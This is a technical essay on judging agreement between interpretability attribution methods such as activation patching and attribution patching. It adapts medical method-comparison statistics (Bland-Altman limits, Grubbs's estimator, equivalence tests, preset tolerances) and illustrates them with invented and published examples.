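This result does not fully hold for normally trained networks. Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching did better than ACDC on two of three tasks in such networks, judged against circuits that researchers worked out by hand. The likely reason for the difference, according to Gupta and colleagues, is that the gradients in their own networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every test. So a network can have a natural-looking distribution of weights without having the natural gradients that attribution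 patching needs.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and perform only one task each. They argue that InterpBench is still useful as a worst-case test, since a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on the largest models. But attribution patching may have failed for a reason specific to these networks, so a failure on InterpBench is weaker evidence against a method than they suggest.

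In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on one network with a built-in circuit and on trained networks. For the network with the built-in circuit, they reported the probability that a connection from the circuit ranks above one from outside it. For the trained networks, they built circuits of many sizes from each method's top-ranked connections and measured how far the circuits' behaviour was from the full model's, with zero as the best result.

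| Method | Built-in circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, recipient task (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, recipient task (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching, averaged gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

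Activation patching was the best method for GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the built-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. But noise from a small sample would tend to push the figure towards 0.5, so a value of 0.28 suggests either a systematic cause, such as the treatment of negative effects, or bad luck with a single small network. They also suggest that activation patching tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

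With a built-in circuit, researchers know which components belong to the circuit but not how large each component's score should be. They can therefore use the circuit to count a method's hits and false alarms, but not to calculate bias or limits of agreement.

Even when a circuit is built into a model, which components belong to it depends somewhat on the intervention. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. They note that this may mean the built-in circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

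### Is activation patching a gold standard?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang call activation patching a "gold-standard causal metric", and Wulff and Cangelosi describe its results as "ground-truth" effects. Both descriptions are correct for one narrow quantity, the effect of a single patch on one output measure for a given pair of inputs. Activation patching measures that effect exactly, apart from rounding.

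The claim is wrong if the measurand is a component's importance to the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network that shows why. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. The exact patching effects depend on which input the researcher starts from:

| Original input | Activations taken from | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both |
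|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In the first row, A and B both seem unimportant because each makes up for the loss of the other. In the second row, each seems responsible for the whole output. All six numbers are correct. According to the paper, the effect of a specified intervention is well defined, but a large effect does not establish that the mechanism is located in that component. Real language models also have backup pathways, so removing an important component sometimes barely changes their behaviour.

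*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (November 2026) examines this limit mathematically and in trained models. Suppose head A feeds into head B. Patching A makes B recompute its output from the changed input, while patching B leaves A's output unchanged. Most combinations of the two outputs therefore never occur when researchers patch one head at a time, so they miss any interaction that appears only in those combinations.

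Ankush Kadu and colleagues calculated how much patching one component at a time can miss if B's output is a straight-line function of A's and the model's output is a cubic polynomial in both. A cubic in two variables has 10 coefficients. Patching A produces states along one line, and patching B produces states along another. A cubic has four coefficients along each line, but the lines cross at the unpatched state and share its value, so the patches determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 quantities. The other three, or 30%, remain unknown. With five components, the cubic has 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 quantities, leaving 71.4% unknown.

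Trained networks don't follow exact straight lines, so their recorded states always contained some information about these interactions. The researchers made 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five tasks, each run with one pair of attention-layer outputs. For each run, they used the connection between the two layers to predict an interaction that single patches would barely reveal. In 171 runs, the interaction's mean square was more than ten times as large when they patched both layers at once as when they patched one at a time. In 180 runs, the ratio of these two mean squares was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions.

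These results show how visible an interaction would be, but not whether the network contains one. To test that directly, the researchers measured the output in four conditions and calculated

contrast = Y(both changed) − Y(A changed) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed)

Here Y is the logit difference, and the researchers held B at its original output when they changed only A. The contrast is zero if B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. In the first row of the tiny network, the contrast is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the two components interact strongly.

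They applied the test to two kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small's recipient circuit. Name Mover heads copy the recipient's name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads steer them away from the other name. Over 31 runs, each with 256 combinations of changes, the typical contrast was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect. The largest contrast in a typical run was 17.4% of that effect. A Name Mover's single-patch effect therefore changed little when the S-Inhibition head's output changed.

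The researchers repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, and the contrasts met both preregistered size limits in every template. One limit, 0.10 logits, was lenient because it was more than ten times the contrast they had already seen. A planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of those contrasts were too close to numerical noise. The researchers therefore treat the whole result as exploratory. They also fixed the Name Mover's output in every condition, so the test can't detect whether S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Mover writes, which is the role attributed to those heads.

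Single patches could not have predicted the small contrast. Predicting the contrasts with a cubic formula fitted to the single-patch results gave a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

Activation patching is a gold standard for judging attribution patching's estimate of a single patch, but only a respected reference for judging whether a method has found the right circuit. Patching pairs of components would reveal more, but the compute required grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs.

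### Estimating error from three methods

If no method gives the true value, comparing two methods can't show which has more error. The variance of their differences is the sum of their error variances, and any division of that sum fits the data. In 1948 the American statistician Frank Grubbs published a solution that uses a third method. If the errors of methods A, B and C are independent of each other and of the true values, then

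var(A − B) = error variance of A + error variance of B

and likewise for the other two pairs. Three equations are enough to find three unknowns, so

error variance of A = (var(A − B) + var(A − C) − var(B − C)) / 2

Suppose the variances of the differences are 0.04 for A − B, 0.05 for A − C and 0.03 for B − C. The error variance of A is then (0.04 + 0.05 − 0.03) / 2 = 0.03. The same calculation gives 0.01 for B and 0.02 for C. If the scores are in logits, the error SDs are about 0.17 logits for A, 0.10 for B and 0.14 for C. B appears to be the most precise method.

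The calculation does not detect constant bias, because adding 0.2 to all of one method's scores does not change any of the variances. The three methods must measure the same quantity in the same unit.

### When methods share their errors

Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. Suppose the errors of B and C have a covariance c, because the two methods tend to be wrong about the same components and in the same direction. The shared part cancels when we subtract C from B, so

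var(B − C) = error variance of B + error variance of C − 2c

Grubbs's formula then overstates the error variance of A by c and understates those of B and C by c. The three variances in the example fit every row of this table equally well:

| Shared covariance c | Error variance of A | Error variance of B | Error variance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
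| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If the errors are independent, Method A is the worst of the three, but if c is 0.03, it is perfect. Using more components would make the estimates of the three variances more precise but would not help determine which row is correct.

Methods that use the same gradients are likely to share errors. Suppose a researcher compares activation patching, attribution patching and a two-point method that averages the starting gradient with the gradient halfway to the new activation. Activation patching has no error for this measurand. Attribution patching uses only the starting gradient, and its error has a variance of 0.04. The estimate from the halfway gradient has an independent error with a variance of 0.01. The two-point method's error variance is therefore (0.04 + 0.01) / 4, or 0.0125. Its error includes half of attribution patching's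 error, so the two methods' errors have a covariance of 0.02.

| Method | Actual error variance | Grubbs's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Two-point method | 0.0125 | −0.0075 |

The exact method appears to be as inaccurate as attribution patching. A variance cannot be negative, so the negative estimate for the two-point method is a sign that an assumption has failed or that the sample is too small. But shared errors do not always produce a negative estimate. In the earlier example, all three estimates were positive whatever the value of c.

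A shared proportional bias causes the same problem. Suppose activation patching measures every effect correctly, while two gradient methods both return exactly half of the true value. If the true effects have an SD of 0.3 logits, Grubbs's formula gives an error SD of zero for the gradient methods, because they never differ from each other, and 0.15 logits for activation patching.

Using more prompts may not help either, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports experiments in which the errors left after averaging over prompts mostly had the same sign. Curvature in the later parts of the network can affect any method that uses gradients through those parts, even if its formula looks different.

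Other shared inputs cause the same problem. For example, two sampling methods for Shapley values that use the same background rows share whatever error those rows introduce, even if each has its own random seed.

A fourth method gives six variances of differences, enough to estimate four error variances and one covariance if the researcher knows which two methods share errors. For attribution methods, it is often simpler to measure errors directly by comparing the methods against activation patching on a random sample of components, or against KernelSHAP run with a very large number of samples on a few predictions. Grubbs's formula is worth using only if such a check is impossible and the methods have little in common.

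### What agreement can show

Researchers often validate one attribution method by comparing it with another. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists SHAP as a common reference and, for images, occlusion, which covers part of the image and records the change in output. Other studies compare several methods and treat high agreement as a sign that the explanation is reliable. Kumar and colleagues, cited in the catalogue, warn that this may only pass on biases the methods share.

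Disagreement between two methods is more informative than agreement. If they estimate the same quantity and their scores differ by D, at least one of them must be wrong by D/2 or more. The scores for component H in the invented network differ by 0.41 logits, so someone who didn't know which method was exact could still tell that one was off by at least 0.2 logits. Agreement puts no bound on the error, since both methods can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

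In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, a paper on machine-learning models used as measuring instruments, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that if two thermometers differ by an amount that depends on the temperature, the difference is not random noise, and it undermines the claim that either one reliably measures temperature. This standard is too strict for the first comparison of two attribution methods, because a steady slope in the differences may disappear after calibration. But if a pattern remains after calibration, averaging over more items will not remove it.

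Agreement is better evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Suppose a network has 12 important heads and 132 unimportant ones, and two methods each wrongly flag 10% of the unimportant heads. The methods will wrongly agree on only about one head if their mistakes are independent, but on about 13 if they make the same mistakes, which is more than the number of important heads.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

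Psychologists have long had to separate real agreement from agreement caused by shared methods. Suppose they measure sociability and anxiety, each with a questionnaire and with an observer's rating. The two questionnaires may correlate only because some people tend to agree with any statement. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of all the correlations between such measures. Two methods should agree about the same trait and also distinguish it from other traits.

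The website Mechanistic Validity proposes using this matrix for neural networks, with circuits in place of traits. A researcher uses several methods to score the components for several tasks, then correlates each pair of score sets. The correlations should be highest for different methods applied to the same circuit, lower for the same method applied to different circuits, and lowest when both differ.

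In this invented example, a researcher compares two pairs of methods on the recipient task and the year task:

| Comparison | First pair of methods | Second pair of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same circuit, different methods | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Different circuits, same method | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Different circuits, different methods | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Studying only one circuit would give the same correlation, 0.70, for both pairs. But the methods in the second pair give similar scores whatever the task, so most of their agreement has little to do with the recipient circuit. They may, for example, give high scores to any head with large activations.

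The molecular study allows a rough version of this test, with models in place of circuits. KernelSHAP's scores for the two SVMs correlated at 0.94 with each other, and at 0.74 and 0.76 with its scores for the neural network. But on the same SVM, KernelSHAP's scores correlated only weakly with those of the exact method. This is the reverse of the order the test requires, which suggests that KernelSHAP's scores partly reflect the method itself. However, the models learned from the same molecules and may really use the same features, and the exact methods may have measured something else.

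The same difficulty arises with circuits, because two tasks can use the same heads. When they do, a high correlation between their circuits under one method is correct. The matrix therefore works best with tasks that other evidence shows to depend on different components.

Convergent validity also shares the weaknesses of correlation. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* counts a Spearman coefficient above 0.8 between two methods as strong agreement, one from 0.5 to 0.8 as moderate agreement, and a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement about which heads belong to the circuit. These cut-offs can conflict. On Llama-3.1-70B, activation patching and attribution patching agree only moderately by Spearman's coefficient (0.60), but the kappa for their top 20 heads is about 0.95. According to the same page, methods may also converge because they share a bias.

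### Random networks as a control

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. Attribution maps for images can still look plausible after researchers randomise the model's weights. Circuit-finding methods and sparse autoencoders have also produced plausible explanations of networks that had learned nothing.

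Two methods could therefore agree on a convincing explanation of a network with no learned mechanism to explain. To guard against this, the paper proposes running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The researcher chooses a measure of how well the explanation fits and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

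With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100, it is 0.0099.

The paper demonstrates the test on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, were much better than random guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But none were significantly better than probes on the same layers of 100 randomised networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers passed the test. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words they receive, so a probe can find it even if the network has learned nothing.

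A similar control can test agreement between attribution methods. Each component of a random network still has a real effect on the network's outputs, so if attribution patching matches activation patching there, it is estimating those effects correctly. But such a match also shows that two methods can agree closely when there is no learned circuit, so their agreement isn't evidence that they have found one.

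The control can also test a single method, whose scores for a trained network should change when a researcher randomises the network's weights. The alphabetical method from the discussion of repeatability would fail this test.

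## When two attribution methods are interchangeable

Two attribution methods are interchangeable for a stated use if switching from one to the other would change the result of that use by no more than the tolerance. They may be interchangeable for one use but not for another. For example, doctors use cardiac-output monitors, which estimate how much blood the heart pumps each minute, both to read the current flow and to see whether it rises after treatment. A monitor that always read 1 litre per minute too high would still measure every change correctly. Odor, Bampoe and Cecconi (2017), in *Cardiac Output Monitoring*, recommend a separate analysis for the second use.

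Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, add that a new scan must be interchangeable with the old one for every kind of information the old one supplies. A shortened spine scan may show worn discs equally well, but doctors also use the omitted images to look for disease in the bone marrow. Activation patching similarly supplies several kinds of information: a ranking of components by effect, and the sign and size of each effect. If attribution patching gives the same ranking, a researcher can use it to rank components but can't yet drop activation patching altogether.

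### The tolerance comes first

Under the clinical rule, the researcher sets a tolerance before seeing the data, then checks whether the limits of agreement lie inside it. MedCalc's guide recommends a stricter version, in which the confidence intervals of the limits must also lie inside the tolerance.

With a tolerance of 10 litres per minute, the two flow meters clearly fail, because even the inner ends of the confidence intervals, −45 and 41, lie outside it. A tolerance of 100 would be too generous for patients, but it illustrates a third possible outcome, an inconclusive result. Seventeen volunteers would be too few to decide either way, because that tolerance contains the limits of agreement, −80 and 76, but not the outer ends of their confidence intervals, −114 and 110.

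Researchers often skip the first step, which is to set acceptable limits in advance. Abu-Arafeh, Jordan and Drummond (2016), in *Reporting of method comparison studies*, checked 42 comparisons from five anaesthesia journals and found that more than half lacked such limits. Of the 32 with several measurements per patient, only five included confidence intervals for the limits of agreement.

### Equal averages are not enough

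Two methods can have nearly equal averages and still differ widely on single items. In the prostate study by Babaei Jandaghi and colleagues, the average volumes from two kinds of ultrasound differed by only 1.5 mL, but the two measurements of a single patient could differ by almost 10 mL.

A non-significant test for a difference is weaker still. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that such a result can mean either that no important difference exists or that the study was too small or noisy to detect one. They recommend an equivalence test, which makes the researcher show that the difference is small. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises basing the tolerance Δ on the smallest effect that would matter. For a mean difference d̄ with SD s over n pairs, the tests use

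t₁ = (d̄ + Δ) / (s/√n)

t₂ = (Δ − d̄) / (s/√n)

The first test checks whether the average difference is above −Δ, and the second checks whether it is below +Δ. Both are significant at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the average difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

The test avoids the mistake of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of agreement, but it still assesses only the average difference. *Intraoperative measurement of the ascending aortic diameter* (2026) compared direct measurements of the aorta with CT scans in six patients, using a tolerance of 2 mm. The average difference was −0.53 mm, with a 90% interval from −1.14 to 0.08 mm, so the methods passed. The limits of agreement, −1.99 to 0.92 mm, were barely within the tolerance. By Bland and Altman's formula, the confidence interval for the lower limit extends to about −3.3 mm, so data from six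 patients can't rule out individual differences well beyond the tolerance.

The eight invented components give a similar result. With a tolerance of 0.30 logits, the equivalence test passes because the 90% interval for the average difference runs from −0.25 to −0.05, even though the two scores for component H differ by 0.41. If two methods both satisfy completeness, their average difference across all features is always zero. With enough features they pass at any tolerance, so the test is useless when applied to all features together.

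Other tests apply the tolerance to the spread of the differences. *Group-sequential analysis may allow for early trial termination* (2017) tests whether the SD of the differences is below a preset benchmark. This suits its example, a study of one observer's repeated measurements, where no bias is expected. The test would be risky for comparing two methods, because if one always scored 0.5 logits higher than the other, the SD would be zero and the test would miss the bias.

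The probability of agreement, which Vallejos reviews, is the probability that two methods differ by no more than the tolerance, so it accounts for both bias and spread. At a tolerance of ±0.10 logits, the methods agree on half of the eight components. Adding the 92 inactive components raises the share to 96%, which would satisfy a 95% requirement even though the methods differ by more than 0.10 on the four largest effects. Like the limits of agreement, the probability should therefore be calculated only over the components that matter.

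### How a 30% tolerance became disputed

Research on cardiac output has a widely used tolerance, but researchers still disagree about it. A fixed number of litres would not work for every patient. As Cecconi, Rhodes and colleagues (2009), in *Bench-to-bedside review*, point out, limits of ±1 litre per minute are good for patients who average 10 litres but poor for children who average 2. Researchers therefore use the percentage error:

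percentage error = 1.96 × SD of the differences / average reference reading

The usual maximum of 30% comes from Critchley and Critchley. The reference method injects cold fluid and tracks the change in blood temperature. They took its precision to be ±20% and argued that a new device should be equally precise. Combining the two independent errors gives √(20² + 20²), or 28.3%, which researchers round up to 30%.

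The calculation is valid only if the reference has a precision of 20%. In an example from Cecconi and colleagues, the new device has a precision of 29%. With one reference reading per patient, the reference has a precision of 18%, the percentage error is 34%, and the device fails. Averaging four reference readings improves the reference's precision to 9% and lowers the percentage error to 30%, so the same device passes. Cecconi and colleagues recommend measuring the precision of the reference in every study and setting a separate target for the new device.

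In *Agreement of minimally invasive pulse wave analysis*, Flick, Müller and colleagues (2026) combined 92 studies of monitors that estimate cardiac output from the shape of the pulse. The pooled percentage error was 44.0% for cardiac output and 49.1% for output adjusted for body size. Both exceed the 30% limit. Other researchers have proposed a limit of 45%, because the precision of the new devices is usually unknown. Only the error for unadjusted cardiac output falls within that limit.

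The 45% limit came from a 2010 meta-analysis that found an average error of 41.3%, so it is hard to tell whether the limit reflects what patients need or what the devices could already achieve. Flick and colleagues say that what counts as acceptable agreement is still under debate.

Neither percentage should be copied into interpretability. Activation patching has no random error on fixed prompts, so the calculation that gave 28.3% would give 20%. The formula also divides by an average, which can be close to zero when attribution scores have mixed signs. For the network with eight positive effects and eight matching negative ones, the average is zero, so the percentage error is undefined.

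### Individual equivalence

Another approach takes its standard from the reference method itself. If two readings from the old instrument already differ by several units, users evidently live with differences of that size. Barnhart, Kosinski and Haber, in *Assessing Individual Agreement*, adapted this idea from tests of whether patients can switch between two versions of a drug. Their index is

(D² between methods − D² between repeats) / (½ × D² between repeats)

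Here D² is the average squared difference, and the repeats are readings from the reference method. The bound, borrowed from the US Food and Drug Administration, is 2.49, so the average squared difference between the methods may be up to 2.25 times that between repeats.

In one example, two instruments measured knee angle in 29 people. The intraclass correlation between the instruments was 0.96, but the squared difference between their readings was about four times that between repeat readings from the manual instrument, so they failed the test for interchangeability.

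The index can change when the methods swap roles. In the earlier example of two programs that estimate Shapley values by sampling, A has a within-item SD of 0.01, B has one of 0.05, and their long-run averages differ with an SD of 0.02. The average squared difference between single runs of A and B is 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0025, or 0.0030.

| Reference | D² between repeats | D² between methods | Ratio | Result |
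|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.0030 | 15 | B cannot replace A |
| B | 0.0050 | 0.0030 | 0.6 | A can replace B |

This makes sense, since a user of the noisy program loses nothing by switching to the precise one, but it also makes a poor reference easy to replace.

A related version subtracts one average squared difference from the other, takes the square root and compares the result with a tolerance in the original units. Handa, Faria and colleagues (2026) used it in *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index* to compare two X-ray views of the hip in 100 young children. Four readers measured the slope of the hip socket. The average squared difference was 14.4 between the two views and 10.1 between readings of the standard view. The square root of the difference, 4.3, is 2.07°, and its upper confidence bound of 2.34° is below the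 tolerance of 3°.

Switching views raises the typical difference, measured as a root mean square, from 3.18° to 3.79°. Handa and colleagues overstate this 0.6° increase when they describe the extra difference as 2.07°. Anyone who uses this version needs to set the tolerance on the same scale as the result.

### A reference that never varies

When activation patching is the reference, the squared difference between its repeated runs is zero, so the index divides by zero. Even an error of 0.001 logits would make the index infinite, and the two methods would not count as equivalent.

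Barnhart and colleagues address this for very precise references by replacing the reference's variance with the largest variance that users could tolerate. Suppose users would accept repeats that stay within 0.10 logits of each other. Dividing 0.10 by 2.77, as in the repeatability coefficient, gives an SD of 0.036. With this SD, the index for the eight components is about 30, far above 2.49. But the 0.10 had to come from outside the data, so the index no longer avoids the need to choose a tolerance.

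One could instead count a new sample of prompts as a repeat, if the aim is to estimate a component's average effect on a task. Activation patching then varies between repeats, but the verdict depends on the number of prompts. Suppose component H has an average effect of 1.20 by activation patching and 0.79 by attribution patching, and each score varies between prompts with an SD of half its average. With samples of 100 prompts, the squared difference between the methods is about 24 times that between repeats of activation patching. With samples of four prompts, it is only 1.7 times as large, and attribution patching passes. It passes because the activation patching average is much less certain in the smaller study, even though the approximation is no better.

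### Three uses of the same eight scores

The eight components show how the verdict changes with the use, although the scores stay the same.

| Use | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the top three | F, G, H | F, G, H | Yes |
| Keep effects above 0.5 | E, F, G, H | F, G, H | No |
| Report effects to within ±0.10 | Exact effects | Limits of −0.44 to +0.14 | No |
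| The same, corrected for the slope | Exact effects | Limits of about ±0.07 | On these data; needs new ones |

The result for the top three applies only to these eight components. Third-placed F and fourth-placed E are only 0.08 logits apart under attribution patching, compared with 0.20 under activation patching, so a similar pair in another network could swap ranks.

The two methods would keep different components at any cutoff from 0.47 up to 1.20, not only at 0.5, where attribution patching drops component E. At a cutoff of 0.25, both would keep C to H.

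The raw scores clearly fail to meet the tolerance for reporting. Four of the eight errors exceed 0.10 logits, and the whole confidence interval for the lower limit of agreement, −0.66 to −0.23, lies outside the tolerance.

The sloping line fitted earlier gives a correction:

corrected score = 1.59 × attribution patching score − 0.10

No corrected score is wrong by more than 0.05, and component E is back in the set scoring above 0.5. But the confidence intervals for the limits of agreement extend to roughly ±0.13, so the corrected scores do not pass the stricter clinical rule, even on the eight components used to fit the line.

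The tolerance also helps plan the next study. Bland and Altman recommended choosing the sample size from the width of the limits' confidence intervals, as *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis* (2020) recounts. If the corrected scores are unbiased and equally accurate on new components, about 30 new components would be enough to bring those intervals inside ±0.10.

### Where a tolerance could come from

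Some medical tolerances come from the measurement process. *MRI‐based synthetic CT shows equivalence to conventional CT* (2021) based its tolerance on how much one observer's repeated measurements vary. *Quantitative evaluation of respiratory motion‐induced blurring in expiratory‐phase CBCT for pancreatic SBRT* (2026) used half the thickness of a scan slice, or 1 mm. Neither approach helps with activation patching, because repeated measurements do not vary and only rounding limits the resolution.

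Other tolerances are based on the consequences of an error. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) cites a tolerance of 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, chosen because that is the change at which patients with back pain say they feel slightly better. *Validation of a novel 3D-printed anthropomorphic pediatric abdomen phantom using photon-counting CT* (2025) reports no tolerance in the literature for the brightness of CT images. It uses 6 units, partly because doctors use differences of 10 units or more to identify certain growths. Interpretability researchers could choose tolerances in the same way.

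Disagreement between the methods can change which components enter a circuit. With a fixed cutoff, each component's tolerance is its distance from that cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5 logits, component H can lose up to 0.70 logits without dropping out, while E can lose only 0.10. A single tolerance for all components would be too strict for H or too lenient for E, so it is simpler to count how many components cross the cutoff.

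A change in which components are selected may not matter, though. Méloux and colleagues found that two circuits with only three connections in common can fail on about the same share of inputs. A researcher who wants to edit a model can therefore set a tolerance for differences in the edited models' behaviour. For example, the researcher could delete each method's selected components from a separate copy of the model, run both copies on new prompts, and require their accuracy to differ by no more than one percentage point. This tests the result the researcher cares about and needs no common unit for the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores agree.

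In an audit, a difference between two attribution methods matters if it changes a decision. Pratama and Tseng's loan system, for instance, bases each written explanation on four features, so a difference between SHAP and LIME matters if it changes those four. The tolerance is then the share of explanations that may change, such as one in 100.

Medicine has a version of individual equivalence for such yes-or-no results. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* (2020) measured how often two readers agreed when both used the standard scan, and subtracted how often they agreed when one used a simplified scan. A reference method that never varies always agrees with itself, so this difference is the share of decisions that change when the other method replaces it. For the eight components, that share is zero if we choose the top three and one in eight if we use the cutoff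 of 0.5.

### Is any tolerance arbitrary?

Silveira and colleagues object that the Bland-Altman method relies on the researcher's judgment, and the same objection applies to the tolerance. Someone has to decide that one changed explanation in 100 is acceptable and two are not, and another auditor might reasonably disagree.

But correlation and overlap also require such a decision. A researcher who calls two methods similar because their correlation exceeds 0.90 has accepted a certain amount of disagreement without stating it in logits. If the methods have equal, independent errors and no bias, the accepted disagreement depends on the spread of the true effects:

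| SD of the true effects | Limits of agreement at r = 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 logits | ±0.09 |
| 0.3 logits | ±0.28 |
| 1.0 logits | ±0.92 |

The same threshold is therefore ten times as lenient in the last row as in the first. Choosing k also sets a tolerance. With k = 3, an error of 0.41 on component H is acceptable, but a much smaller error that moved E above F would not be. This tolerance is a good choice when someone will use three components, but it is arbitrary if k is just a round number.

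The objection is right that a researcher who sees the results first can pick a tolerance that the methods will pass. Setting the tolerance in advance prevents this, and readers with other needs can still apply their own if the study reports the limits. It also helps to report the smallest tolerance at which the methods would have passed. Under the stricter clinical rule, this is 0.66 logits for the eight raw scores and about 0.13 for the corrected ones.

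### What a comparison should report

Abu-Arafeh and colleagues drew up a list of 13 items for medical comparisons. Much of it carries over to attribution methods, with some additions:

- the intended use, the tolerance, the reason for it, and whether the researcher set it before seeing the scores
- the output, baseline, units and settings of each method
- how the researcher chose the inputs, prompts and components, and how many scores come from each
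- a plot of the differences, with the bias and the limits of agreement (sloping if necessary) and their confidence intervals
- the repeatability of any method with a random step
- how often switching methods would change the decision
- the paired scores and the code

One of the 13 items checks that the sample covers a wide enough range of values. The researcher pairs each component's score from one method with a random component's score from the other. If these shuffled pairs also fall within the tolerance, the study can't show agreement, because any two components would have passed. The 92 inactive components fail this check because 95% of their shuffled pairs differ by at most about 0.03 logits. The eight active components pass, since their shuffled scores often differ by more than 0.5 logits.
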